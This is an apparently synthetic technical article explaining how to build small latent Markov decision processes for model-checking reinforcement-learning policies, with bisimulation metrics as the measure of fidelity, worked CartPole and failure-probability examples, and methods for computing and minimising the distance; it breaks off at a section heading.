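# Small latent Markov decision processes for verifying learned policies, with bisimulation metrics as the measure of fidelity

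## Why learned latent models are often too large or too unfaithful to verify

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The result is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation, usually implemented today as a neural network. A policy can do well on average and still fail in a way that nobody has seen yet. For systems with finitely many states, engineers check for failures by *model checking*, in which a program takes an explicit model of the system and exhaustively computes whether a failure can occur or how probable it is.

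Most environments in reinforcement learning have infinitely many states and unknown transition probabilities, so an engineer can only study them by running them. One remedy is to learn a finite model from those runs, check the policy in that model, and apply the result to the original environment with an error margin. Learned models of environments, often called world models or latent models, are common, but most were built for planning. A model that is good enough for planning can have too many states to enumerate, or be wrong about the events that a safety check concerns.

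### A pole, a cart and a nine-bit code

In CartPole, a standard test task, a cart carries a hinged pole along a straight track. At every time step the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Four numbers describe the situation: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of the pole's tip. The task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns each state an action or a distribution over actions.

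We compare policies by adding up their rewards, usually after multiplying each reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

Safety questions tend to concern events rather than rewards, so an MDP for verification also has *labels*, facts about a state that a specification can refer to. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) labels a CartPole state unsafe if the cart's position reaches 1.5 or the pole's angle reaches 0.15 radians, about 8.6 degrees. It then computes the discounted probability that the policy reaches an unsafe state before the episode ends. This *discounted reachability* weights an arrival after t steps by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a failure after 10 steps counts for 0.90 and one after 100 steps for 0.37. As γ approaches 1, the discounted probability approaches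 the ordinary one.

A *latent MDP* is a smaller MDP whose states are codes for states of the original environment, the *target process*. Delgrange and colleagues encoded CartPole's states in nine bits, which gives 512 latent states. Three of the bits copy labels (the two above and a marker for the reset between episodes), and the encoder learns the other six. One *embedding function*, φ, maps each real state to its code, and another, ψ, maps latent actions to real ones. In CartPole, ψ leaves the actions unchanged because the real actions are only "left" and "right". In Pendulum, where the controller may apply any torque between −2 and 2, the latent MDP has three actions and ψ turns each into a torque.

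A policy on the 512 codes can run on the real cart or in the latent MDP. On the cart, φ encodes the measured state, the policy picks a latent action, ψ converts that action into one the cart can execute, and the cart moves to its next state. In the latent MDP, the policy picks actions the same way, but the next code is drawn from a table of probabilities. The policy is checked in the latent MDP, so how reliable the check is for the real cart depends on how closely the table matches the cart's behavior.

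### Two ways to compare distributions

For a given state and action, the cart yields one distribution over next codes (take the real next state and encode it), and the latent table yields another. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. On a finite set it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. With three codes for upright, leaning and fallen:

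P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)  
Total variation = ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

The *Wasserstein distance* also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least total cost of turning P into Q, where moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the distance. With upright at 0, leaning at 1 and fallen at 2:

Move 0.1 from upright to fallen, a distance of 2  
Wasserstein distance = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

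If Q had put the extra 0.1 on leaning instead of fallen, the total variation would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would drop to 0.1. The two measures are equal if every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1, and *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses this fact for discrete latent models. This distance suits latent states that are only binary codes, because codes that differ in one bit, such as 010 and 011, need not represent similar situations.

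### What a model checker needs

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, set out the input of the model checker Storm: a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, the transition probabilities, and the labels. Tools of this kind now very often list every state, transition and probability explicitly in memory, according to Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, a paper by tool developers on a shared file format. Their example MDP has four states, and its whole transition table fits in five rows:

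| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | s1: 0.5, s2: 0.5 |
| s0 | b | s2: 0.2, s3: 0.8 |
| s1 | a | s0: 0.9, s1: 0.1 |
| s2 | a | s2: 1 |
| s3 | a | s3: 1 |

Only s3 carries the label g. State s2 is a trap, because it leads only to itself. From s1 the process eventually returns to s0, so s0 and s1 have the same probability x of eventually reaching g. If the policy chooses a or b with equal probability in s0, then x = ½ × ½x + ½ × 0.8, which gives x ≈ 0.53. Always choosing b gives x = 0.8, the highest probability any policy can achieve.

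Storm solves the same kind of equations for much larger models. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game with 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and find that the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. The calculation needs an equation for every state and a term for every nonzero probability, so most learned models can't be verified this way.

### Size

Dreamer is a series of reinforcement learning agents that train on the predictions of their own world model. Its second and third versions use a code of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. *DreamFormer* (2026), a more recent model for robotic manipulation, uses 64 variables instead, which squares that number. It also combines the code with a continuous hidden state, so listing every code would still not list every state of the model.

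These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because a run of the policy visits only a tiny share of the codes, and a model checker can work "on the fly", exploring only the part of the process relevant to the question, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. This helps less with a learned model. Neural networks usually produce probabilities through a softmax, a function whose outputs are never exactly zero, so every code is a possible successor of every other code. Deleting the tiny probabilities produces a different model, and one then has to account for the difference.

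If nearly all entries are nonzero, the table is dense, and the number of entries per action is the square of the number of states. The memory figures below assume eight bytes per entry.

| Latent code | States | Entries per action | Memory per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits (CartPole) | 512 | 262,144 | 2 MB |
| 14 bits (LunarLander) | 16,384 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.1 GB |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 34 GB |
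| 32 variables of 32 values | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁹⁶ | out of reach |

The board game has more states than the 14-bit model but is much easier to store, because each state has two transitions on average. A dense table of the game would need about 505 million entries per action. Storm can compress the game further, into a decision diagram (a graph that shares repeated parts of the table) with 946 nodes. That compression relies on regularities in the game's rules, and a learned table may not have any. Delgrange and colleagues ran into the size limit with fairly small models. For LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, they cut the code to 14 bits and the latent actions to three so that verification would scale better.

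Planners mostly avoid this problem, which is probably why the designers of world models have not worried about it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a planner steers a ball through a maze by sampling 300 candidate plans of five actions each. It needs predictions only for those plans, and no table. But a huge model rules out exact planning, which computes the best action for every state, and verification, which has to account for every branch. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the same two obstacles, the need for an explicit finite model and the computation required to explore it, to explain why methods that construct provably correct policies remain impractical in open-ended domains.

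### Fidelity

A 512-state table is no use if it describes the wrong process. Many world models learn their code by training a decoder to rebuild the camera image from it, with a penalty for error over all pixels. A patterned background covers more pixels than a thin pole, so it can contribute more to that error. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) objects that Dreamer's decoders can favour visual fidelity over the dynamics that matter for control. Encoding irrelevant detail harms verification partly by enlarging the model. A single bit that records whether a background lamp is on doubles the 512 states to 1,024 and quadruples the dense transition table. It also splits the training data for each pole position in two, which hurts planning. As Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a model need not reproduce every detail, only the properties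 that its purpose requires.

Dropping a detail that matters is worse than keeping a useless one. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, a block sits in a random place. It is visible in the camera image but not in the ball's position and velocity readings. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent codes and actions into cells. In the world model's own latent space, 96–97% of safe transitions shared a cell with an unsafe one.

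That number depends on how coarse the cells are (with twice as many latent cells it falls to 84–86%), so a second test is more informative. It used 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the position of the block, which made the same action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. In every pair, both scenes fell into the same cell. The images showed the block, but the encoder discarded that information. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and 98% of the pairs still shared a cell. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels reduced this to 9%.

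The loss made the planner both too cautious and unsafe. Mootz and colleagues put a safety filter on the planner and calibrated it to let through about 2% of unsafe actions. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals. With a filter on the world model's latent space, it reached only 39%, because the filter rejected so many safe actions. In tests on recorded actions, that filter still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. With the separate safety encoder, the planner again reached 72%. These results come from one maze and one world model, but the mechanism is general.

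Merged states are a more basic problem for a model checker, which computes one probability per latent state. If one code covers both a ball about to hit a block and a ball with a free path, that probability is wrong for at least one of them. Copying the labels into the code, as in the CartPole model, prevents a state that is already unsafe from being merged with a safe one, but it does not separate two states that are both safe now and have different futures. For example, a pole at 0.1 radians has the same labels whether it is swinging back or falling outward.

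Sometimes a latent model is unfaithful because its observations lack information relevant to safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. A safety filter that used only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, the filter never failed. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice, and the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model checker would have used the same overly optimistic probabilities. Better encoder training cannot fix this, because an encoder cannot recover information missing from its observations.

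Prediction errors also build up over time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3 and two other current world models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on CartPole and two similarly simple tasks. They started each model from a real situation, fed it the recorded actions, and let it predict from its own predictions. They then compared the results with the model's encodings of what actually happened, scoring perfect agreement as 100%. On CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 that received one camera frame and the true velocities scored 79.5% after 10 steps and 5.0% after 30. Its controller still earned a reward of 865, against 878 for the same method with full access to the state. LeWM with the same inputs scored 94.4% after 30 steps but earned a reward of only 195. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from simple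 deterministic tasks, not as a verdict on all world models, but they show that a high reward does not guarantee an accurate model.

Small errors in a model's one-step predictions add up over long runs. If the model's distribution over next codes is within total variation 0.01 of the true one in every state, a run of the model can be paired with a run of the real process so that both pass through the same codes for 30 steps with probability at least 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Over 200 steps, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.13. A planner can tolerate some drift because it observes the real situation and replans every few steps. A model checker uses only the model's probabilities from the initial state to the end, so no new observations correct the drift.

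The direction of the error matters too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, outside its training data, predicted the robot would jump straight from the failure region to a safe state. A planner would take that route, and a model checker would report it as safe.

### The resulting requirement

Verification therefore needs a latent model that is small enough to enumerate, has explicit probabilities, and is close to the target process by a measure we can estimate. Shrinking the model makes fidelity harder to maintain, because fewer codes force more states to share one. The code should use its few bits to distinguish states whose labels, rewards or futures differ.

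Several obvious measures of closeness fail, including task reward, as the CartPole results show. Accuracy in predicting the next code is not enough on its own, because a model with a single latent state predicts its next state perfectly, and training can collapse towards such a code. Matching how often each state occurs also fails, because it ignores how the process moves from one state to the next, as Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*. For example, one cart might switch between the left and right half of its track at every step, while another picks a half by coin toss each time. Both spend half their time on the left, but the first never spends two successive steps there, while the second does so a quarter of the time. The measure has to compare both what holds in two states now and where each of them leads, step after step, as the bisimulation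 metric does.

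## The bisimulation metric

Two states are *bisimilar* if the same facts hold in both and they have equal chances of moving to states that also match, and so on at every later step. Computer scientists first used bisimilarity as a yes-or-no test of whether two processes behave alike. The bisimulation metric turns this test into a distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and larger for states whose futures differ more or sooner.

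### Exact bisimulation

Larsen and Skou defined bisimulation for probabilistic processes in 1989. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition for Markov chains. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once a policy fixes how actions are chosen. A partition of the chain's states into groups is a *bisimulation* if any two states in the same group have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig adapted the definition to MDPs by requiring equal rewards and applying the conditions to each action separately.

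Bisimilar states only need to have the same total probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Suppose one state leads to a pole fallen to the left with probability 0.1 and to the right with probability 0.2, and another state has these probabilities swapped. The two can still be bisimilar if the two fallen states are, since the total is 0.3 in both cases. Similarly, if the background lamp that doubled the CartPole model to 1,024 states affects neither the cart nor the policy, each lamp-on state is bisimilar to its lamp-off copy. Merging the copies gives back the 512 states without changing any probability that a model checker would compute. Vlasman, Nanah Ji and colleagues note that such merging often speeds up probabilistic model checking.

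An algorithm can find the coarsest bisimulation by splitting groups of states until no more splits are needed. In the four-state example from the previous section, with the policy that tosses a coin in s0, only s3 carries the label g, so the first grouping is {s0, s1, s2} and {s3}. State s0 moves to s3 with probability 0.4, while s1 and s2 cannot reach s3 in one step, so s0 gets its own group. State s1 then separates from the trap s2 because s1 moves into the group {s0} with probability 0.9 and s2 does not, so no two states in this model are bisimilar. The algorithm needs a second round to separate s1 and s2 because they differ only two steps ahead.

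The procedure takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations for |S| states and |A| actions. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell (2012) proved that deciding bisimilarity is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time but probably does not speed up much on parallel hardware.

The test is a problem for learned models because it requires exact equality. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates this with two states, s and t, that lead to a third state, v, with slightly different probabilities. If no state earns a reward, all the states are bisimilar. If v earns a reward, however small, s and t are bisimilar only if their probabilities of reaching v are exactly equal. Probabilities from data or a neural network will almost never be exactly equal. The test also ignores the size of the difference, so states with failure probabilities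 of 0.01 and 0.010001 are not bisimilar, and neither are states with 0.01 and 0.9.

### The metric as a fixed point

It is not enough to ask for a distance that is zero exactly for bisimilar states. Setting the distance to 0 for bisimilar pairs and 1 for all others would satisfy that, and it would tell us nothing new. Ferns and colleagues therefore also wanted the distance to change smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. For a fixed policy, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the reward version of the metric is

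d(s, t) = (1 − γ) · |R(s) − R(t)| + γ · W_d(P(s), P(t))

Here R(s) is the expected reward in s and P(s) is the distribution over its next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, with d itself as the distance between states. Two states are close if their rewards are close and we can pair up their next states so that the paired states are close.

Since d appears on both sides, the formula is an equation to solve. One starts with d = 0 for every pair, computes the right-hand side for each, substitutes the results for d, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two candidates for d by at most γ, a property that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits to Ferns and colleagues. So for γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and the rounds converge to it. Many papers omit the factor (1 − γ), which makes every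 distance 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

The label version has no reward term:

d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and γ · W_d(P(s), P(t)) otherwise

Delgrange and colleagues use the reward version for questions about return and the label version for questions about reaching states. Both are *pseudometrics*, because two different states can be at distance zero. The definition also works when there are infinitely many states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) constructs a solution in which two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

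The formulas so far compare two states of one process, but verification requires comparing a real cart with a table of 512 codes. The standard method is to form the *disjoint union*, which puts the states of both processes into a single process with no transitions between the two parts. Every real state s then has a distance to its code φ(s), and the distance between the two processes is the distance between their initial states. The processes need to share only their labels and the scale of their rewards, so the method doesn't require a predefined distance between cart positions and bit strings.

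### A failure probability of 0.01 against 0.02

Suppose state A of the target process moves to a failed state with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays in A. Its latent counterpart B fails with probability 0.02 at each step and otherwise stays in B. Failure is permanent in both processes and carries the label "failed". The two failed states are bisimilar, so the distance between them is 0. The label distance from A or B to either failed state is 1.

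To find the label distance x between A and B, pair their next steps as well as possible. Both fail with probability 0.01, only B fails with probability 0.01, and both survive with probability 0.98. The pairs in which only B fails cost 1 each, and the pairs in which both survive cost x again:

x = γ · (0.01 × 1 + 0.98 × x), so x = 0.01γ / (1 − 0.98γ)

The discounted probability v of ever failing, for a state that fails with probability p per step, solves a similar equation:

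v = γ · (p + (1 − p) · v), so v = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted failure probability from A | 0.083 | 0.497 |
| Discounted failure probability from B | 0.153 | 0.664 |
| Gap between them | 0.070 | 0.167 |
| Label distance | 0.076 | 0.332 |

The label distance is an upper bound on the gap. It is nearly tight at γ = 0.9 but about twice the gap at γ = 0.99, because it counts a full difference of 1 as soon as one run has failed and the other has not, even if the other fails later. A later fails with discounted probability 0.083 at γ = 0.9 and 0.497 at γ = 0.99. The true gap is therefore the label distance times 1 − 0.083 in the first case and 1 − 0.497 in the second, which gives 0.070 and 0.167.

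The reward version does give that credit. With a reward of 1 in the failed states and 0 elsewhere, it adds (1 − γ), discounted, for each step on which only one of the two runs has failed, and it adds nothing once both have. The reward distances are 0.070 and 0.167, which exactly equal the gaps. Encoding the event as a reward may therefore be worthwhile when the question is about a single failure event.

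Ferns and colleagues also studied a distance that takes less computation, which compares the next states by total variation over the bisimulation groups instead of by W_d. A, B and the failed states form three groups. Nearly all of A's probability stays at A and nearly all of B's stays at B, so the total variation is 0.99 and the distance at γ = 0.9 is 0.89. It would still be 0.89 if B failed with probability 0.010001. In experiments on a 5 × 5 grid, this distance was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But when they used it to merge nearby states at high γ, the result jumped abruptly from no states merged to all states merged.

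### The largest disagreement over formulas

Desharnais and colleagues used logic to define the metric in work published in 1999 and 2004. Their formulas have a value between 0 and 1 in each state, rather than being simply true or false. The formula "failed" has the value 1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere. Four operations build larger formulas: taking γ times the expected value of a formula at the next step, replacing a value f by 1 − f, taking the smaller of two values, and subtracting a constant and rounding negative results up to 0. The distance between two states is the largest difference between a formula's values in them, or more exactly the supremum, since possibly no formula attains it. Fatmi et al. describe this characterization in their account of the probabilistic bisimilarity distance.

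In the example with γ = 0.9, we can build formulas whose values at A and B differ by amounts approaching the label distance of 0.076. The first formula is the discounted probability of failing at the next step, minus 0.009, with the value set to 1 in states that have already failed. It is 0 at A and 0.009 at B. The second formula is built the same way, but with the first formula in place of "failed" for the next step. It is still 0 at A, but 0.017 at B. Further repetitions give 0.024 at B and so on, approaching 0.076. The fixed-point calculation yields the same numbers round by round.

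Hardly anyone would want to verify a formula with so many nested subtractions, so the metric bounds many more properties than a typical safety check needs. It can be large even when two states agree on every property of interest. Suppose that one state tosses a coin now and moves to one of two unlabelled states. From one of these the process fails on the next step, and from the other it never fails. Another state waits one step and then tosses the coin. From both starting states, the process fails after exactly two steps with probability ½, and each sequence of labels has the same probability. But the label distance between them is γ²/2, or 0.405 at γ = 0.9. A formula can distinguish them by using the probability of failure as it stands after one step, which is already 0 or 1 in the first process but still ½ in the second.

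That difference matters to a controller that could still intervene after the first step. If the policy is fixed and the specification concerns only which labels occur and when, the difference doesn't matter and the metric is too pessimistic. So a small distance is sufficient for a good latent model, but not necessary.

### One policy or all actions

The formulas above assume a fixed policy. Ferns and colleagues originally defined the metric over all actions, by computing the right-hand side for each action and taking the largest result. Two states are then close only if every action has similar consequences in both, including actions that no sensible policy would take.

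*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example of how pessimistic the all-actions distance is. In state s, action a earns a reward of K at every step and action b earns nothing. In state t, the rewards are swapped. The best achievable return is 10K from both states at γ = 0.9, yet the all-actions distance between them is K, the largest possible with rewards between 0 and K. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden had earlier handled this case with *lax* bisimulation, which lets action a in one state match action b in the other but still has to consider bad actions.

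Castro fixed this by averaging the rewards and transitions over the actions that the policy picks and then comparing the resulting chains. If the policy takes a in s and b in t, the distance between s and t is zero. This version suits verification, which concerns what one particular policy will do.

The fixed-policy distance can be larger than the all-actions distance. If two states are bisimilar for every action but the policy acts differently in them, the all-actions distance is zero and the fixed-policy distance may be positive. Averaging also hides some differences. A policy that chooses by coin toss between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1 has the same R(s) as a policy whose only action has reward ½. Most importantly, a small fixed-policy distance does not imply that the states behave similarly under any other policy.

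### Which quantities the metric bounds

A quantity is *Lipschitz* in a distance, with constant L, if its values in two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. A verification result carries over from the latent MDP to the target process only for Lipschitz quantities, and the guarantee weakens as L grows.

| Quantity | Version of the metric | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted probability of reaching a label | Label | 1 |
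| The same, passing only through states with a given label | Label | 1 |
| Probability of reaching a label within k steps | Label | γ^(−k) |
| Discounted sum of rewards under the policy | Reward, fixed policy | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Highest achievable discounted sum of rewards | Reward, all actions | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Probability of ever reaching a label | Label | None |
| Long-run average reward | Reward | None |

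The constant of 1 for discounted reachability follows from the logical definition, since repeatedly applying "failed now, or else γ times the expected value at the next step" gives that probability in the limit. For rewards, Castro proved the bound for a fixed policy, and Ferns and colleagues proved it for the best achievable return. The factor 1/(1 − γ) grows with γ only as fast as the largest possible sum of rewards, which is also 1/(1 − γ). In the worked example at γ = 0.9, the sums from A and B differ by exactly 0.070/0.1 = 0.70, so the bound would fail with any smaller constant.

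For a deadline of k steps, we undo the discount by multiplying the metric by γ^(−k). This is enough because every step at which the two runs might first differ has a weight of at least γ^k in the metric. The constant depends heavily on γ. For a deadline of 100 steps, it is 2.73 at γ = 0.99 and about 38,000 at γ = 0.9. In the worked example, A fails within 100 steps with probability 0.634 and B with probability 0.867, a gap of 0.23. At γ = 0.99, the bound on that gap is 2.73 × 0.332, or 0.91, which is correct but too weak to be of much use.

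For events with no deadline, no constant multiple of the label distance bounds the difference in probability between two states. For example, one state may never fail while another fails with probability one in a million per step. At γ = 0.99 their label distance is about 0.0001, but the second state eventually fails with probability 1. With a reward of 1 for the failed state, the long-run average reward is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second.

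### Computing the distance for finite chains

The simplest method is to run the fixed-point calculation round by round. After n rounds the error is at most γ^n, so an accuracy of 0.001 takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Each round solves one optimal-transport problem for every pair of states and, in the all-actions version, for every action. Ferns and colleagues give the running time for one such problem as |S|² log |S|, but the later *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a worst case of |S|³ log |S|. The 512-state CartPole model has 130,816 pairs of states, so computing all its distances to within 0.001 for one policy at γ = 0.99 would require solving about 90 million transport problems.

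In theory, the distance can be computed exactly in polynomial time. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2017), in *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances*, explain that Chen, van Breugel and Worrell proved this by writing the distance as the solution of a linear program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. The number of constraints can be exponential in the number of states, but the ellipsoid method requires only a way to find one that the current guess violates. According to Tang and van Breugel, this amounts to solving a minimum-cost-flow problem. However, the ellipsoid method is notoriously slow in practice.

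Bacci and colleagues instead start from a pairing of the two states' transitions and improve it step by step, exploring only the pairs of states that the requested distance depends on. They tested the method on randomly generated chains with random waiting times between steps, where it was on average orders of magnitude faster than both the repeated rounds and their own linear program.

This method also helps with verification because any valid pairing, even a poor one, gives an upper bound on the distance. If A and B in the worked example run independently, exactly one of them fails at a given step with probability 0.0296, and the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.21 instead of 0.076, which is looser but still safe. The repeated rounds start at zero and approach the distance from below, so a result taken after n rounds needs γ^n added before it can be used in a guarantee.

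Calo and colleagues showed in 2024 that pairings can define the bisimulation metric as well as help compute it. A pairing here runs the two chains side by side and allows any dependence between them, as long as each still follows its own transition probabilities and neither depends on the other's future. The metric is the smallest expected sum of discounted reward differences over all such pairings, multiplied by (1 − γ). Researchers in optimal transport had been studying the same quantity under the name *bicausal* transport distance, and Calo and colleagues report that they found no earlier statement that the two are identical. The two coin-tossing states above are a positive distance apart only because neither chain may depend on the other's future. If the pairing could use the outcome of the second process's toss in advance, we could match every failing run with a failing run, and the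 distance would be zero.

The identity leads to a smaller linear program. Each variable is the discounted frequency with which the joint run moves from one particular pair of states to another, so two chains with m and n states need m²n² variables. The number of constraints is also polynomial. Two chains of 512 states still need 69 billion variables, so Calo and colleagues solve the program approximately with Sinkhorn Value Iteration, which combines the repeated rounds with a fast approximate method for optimal transport.

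The method's guarantee on the number of iterations is very conservative. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 for two chains of 512 states would take about 400 million iterations, and the proof assumes that the method solves an inner equation exactly at each iteration. In experiments, the estimates converged at about the same rate when the method took only one step towards solving that equation. In 2026, Calo and colleagues used a related linear program to obtain gradients of the distance, so that a model can be adjusted to reduce the distance.

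All of these methods need both chains to be finite, and most also need the transition probabilities. A real cart's chain is not finite, and its transition probabilities are unknown. Castro avoids the transport problem for deterministic MDPs, in which each state and action has a single next state, so the distance between next-state distributions is the distance between two states. A neural network can then learn the metric from sampled transitions, even in continuous environments. But its estimate may be too low, and a latent MDP usually has random transitions even if the target process does not. To get a guarantee, researchers usually bound the metric by the latent model's one-step prediction errors instead of computing it.

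### Without a discount

Discounting suits safety poorly, since a crash after 1,000 steps is as bad as one after 10. Setting γ = 1 in the definition requires dropping the factor (1 − γ), which would otherwise erase all rewards. The equation can then have many solutions. For two states that never change and earn the same reward, it becomes d = 0 + d, which any number satisfies.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines the metric as the value of a game. A challenger picks an action in one of the two states to expose a difference. A matcher responds with an action in the other state and chooses how to pair the next states. The challenger receives the difference in reward, and the game continues from the new pair. The game gives the all-actions metric if the matcher must copy the challenger's action, and the lax metric if the matcher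 can choose any action. With a fixed policy, the challenger has no choice to make, and the matcher only chooses the best pairing.

The value of the game is unique even at γ = 1. It is the smallest nonnegative solution of the equation, and the repeated rounds converge to it if they start from zero. It bounds differences in optimal total reward with a constant of 1, as long as those totals are finite. When the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, it also bounds how much more reward the process collects from one starting state than from another before the effect of the starting state fades. In the worked example, with a reward of 1 for failure, the distance at γ = 1 is 50, the difference between the expected times to failure from A (100 steps) and B (50 steps).

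The value can also be infinite, and Zurek and colleagues study conditions that rule this out. One sufficient condition is that, under the same action, any two states share at least some fixed amount α of probability on common next states. The distance is then at most the largest difference in reward divided by α. A latent model can't meet this condition, because a real state and a latent state in a disjoint union have no next states in common. More fundamentally, if the long-run average rewards of the two processes differ at all, the differences add up forever and the distance is infinite, and a learned model will almost always be off by some small amount.

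The label version never exceeds 1, so it stays finite even without a discount, and researchers in verification have studied the undiscounted form since at least 2007. But without a discount, a tiny change in a probability can cause a large change in the distance, which is the problem the metric was meant to solve. Between a state that never fails and one that fails with probability ε per step, the undiscounted label distance is 0 if ε = 0 and 1 for every positive ε. Between A and B it is 0.5, although both eventually fail with certainty. In a task that restarts after every episode and so runs forever, even a rare recurring mismatch eventually occurs, which pushes the distance to 1. With γ below 1, small errors in the model cause only small distances, but events much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away have little effect on the distance.

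## Finding a small model by minimising the bisimulation distance

The bisimulation metric measures how far a small model is from the target process, so we can find a small model by searching for the one at the smallest distance. The search is easiest when the target process is finite and we know its probabilities. We can then merge bisimilar states to make the model smaller without losing fidelity. Shrinking it further introduces errors, and finding the best model of a given size is computationally hard.

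### Merging bisimilar states

The splitting algorithm from the previous section is called *partition refinement*. *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) describes the standard implementation, which keeps a queue of groups to use as *splitters*. For each splitter, the algorithm computes every state's probability of moving into it and separates states of the same group whose probabilities differ. The new subgroups then join the queue, except the largest one. Leaving out the largest is safe because the probability of moving into it follows from the others by subtraction. This also limits each state to at most about log₂|S| splitters.

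The running time is therefore roughly the number of transitions times log₂|S|. A dense CartPole model with 512 states and two actions needs about 4.7 million operations, compared with 268 million under the earlier figure of |A||S|³.

Each final group becomes one state of the *quotient* and keeps the transition probabilities that its members share.

Mohagheghi and Salehi speed up the procedure by training a classifier on small versions of a model to predict the groups of states in a large version. Refinement then splits any predicted group whose states are not all bisimilar. Bisimilar states that the classifier separates stay separate, so the quotient may be larger than necessary, but it is still correct if each predicted group contains only states with the same labels.

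### Merging nearly bisimilar states

Exact merging rarely helps when transition probabilities are estimated, because the estimates are almost never exactly equal. Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, therefore allow small changes to the probabilities before merging. They define an *ε-quotient* of a Markov chain as the result of changing each state's transition probabilities so that the absolute changes sum to at most ε, and then merging all states that have become bisimilar.

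If a property depends only on the first k labels, its probability in an ε-quotient differs from its probability in the original model by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)^k. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 for 10 steps and 0.39 for 100 steps, so an ε that looks small can be too large for a long run.

Kiefer and Tang proved that deciding whether a chain has an ε-quotient with k states is NP-complete, and NP-hard even for k = 5. Their proof encodes the Subset Sum problem, which asks whether some numbers from a list add up to N. One state, s, moves to states s₁, s₂ and so on with probabilities proportional to the numbers in the list. Another state, t, moves to t₁ with a probability proportional to N, and otherwise to t₂. The permitted changes are just large enough to make each sᵢ bisimilar to either t₁ or t₂. The chain shrinks to five states only if s and t can also merge, which requires the numbers for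 the states merged with t₁ to add up to N.

Merging any two states within ε of each other is an unreliable shortcut, because this closeness is not transitive. State s₃ can be close to both s₁ and s₂ even when s₁ and s₂ are further apart. In an example by Kiefer and Tang, s₁ and s₂ look equally suitable for merging with s₃, but merging s₂ with s₃ gives an ε-quotient, while merging s₁ with s₃ requires changing some state's probabilities by more than ¼.

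Kiefer and Tang's algorithms run in polynomial time and merge states in rounds. In each round, they change the model by at most ε and then take an exact quotient. The errors add up, so i rounds give an iε-quotient. The algorithms do not always find the smallest model, but on slightly perturbed versions of standard benchmark models they recovered the structure of the unperturbed models' quotients.

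### The closest model of a given size

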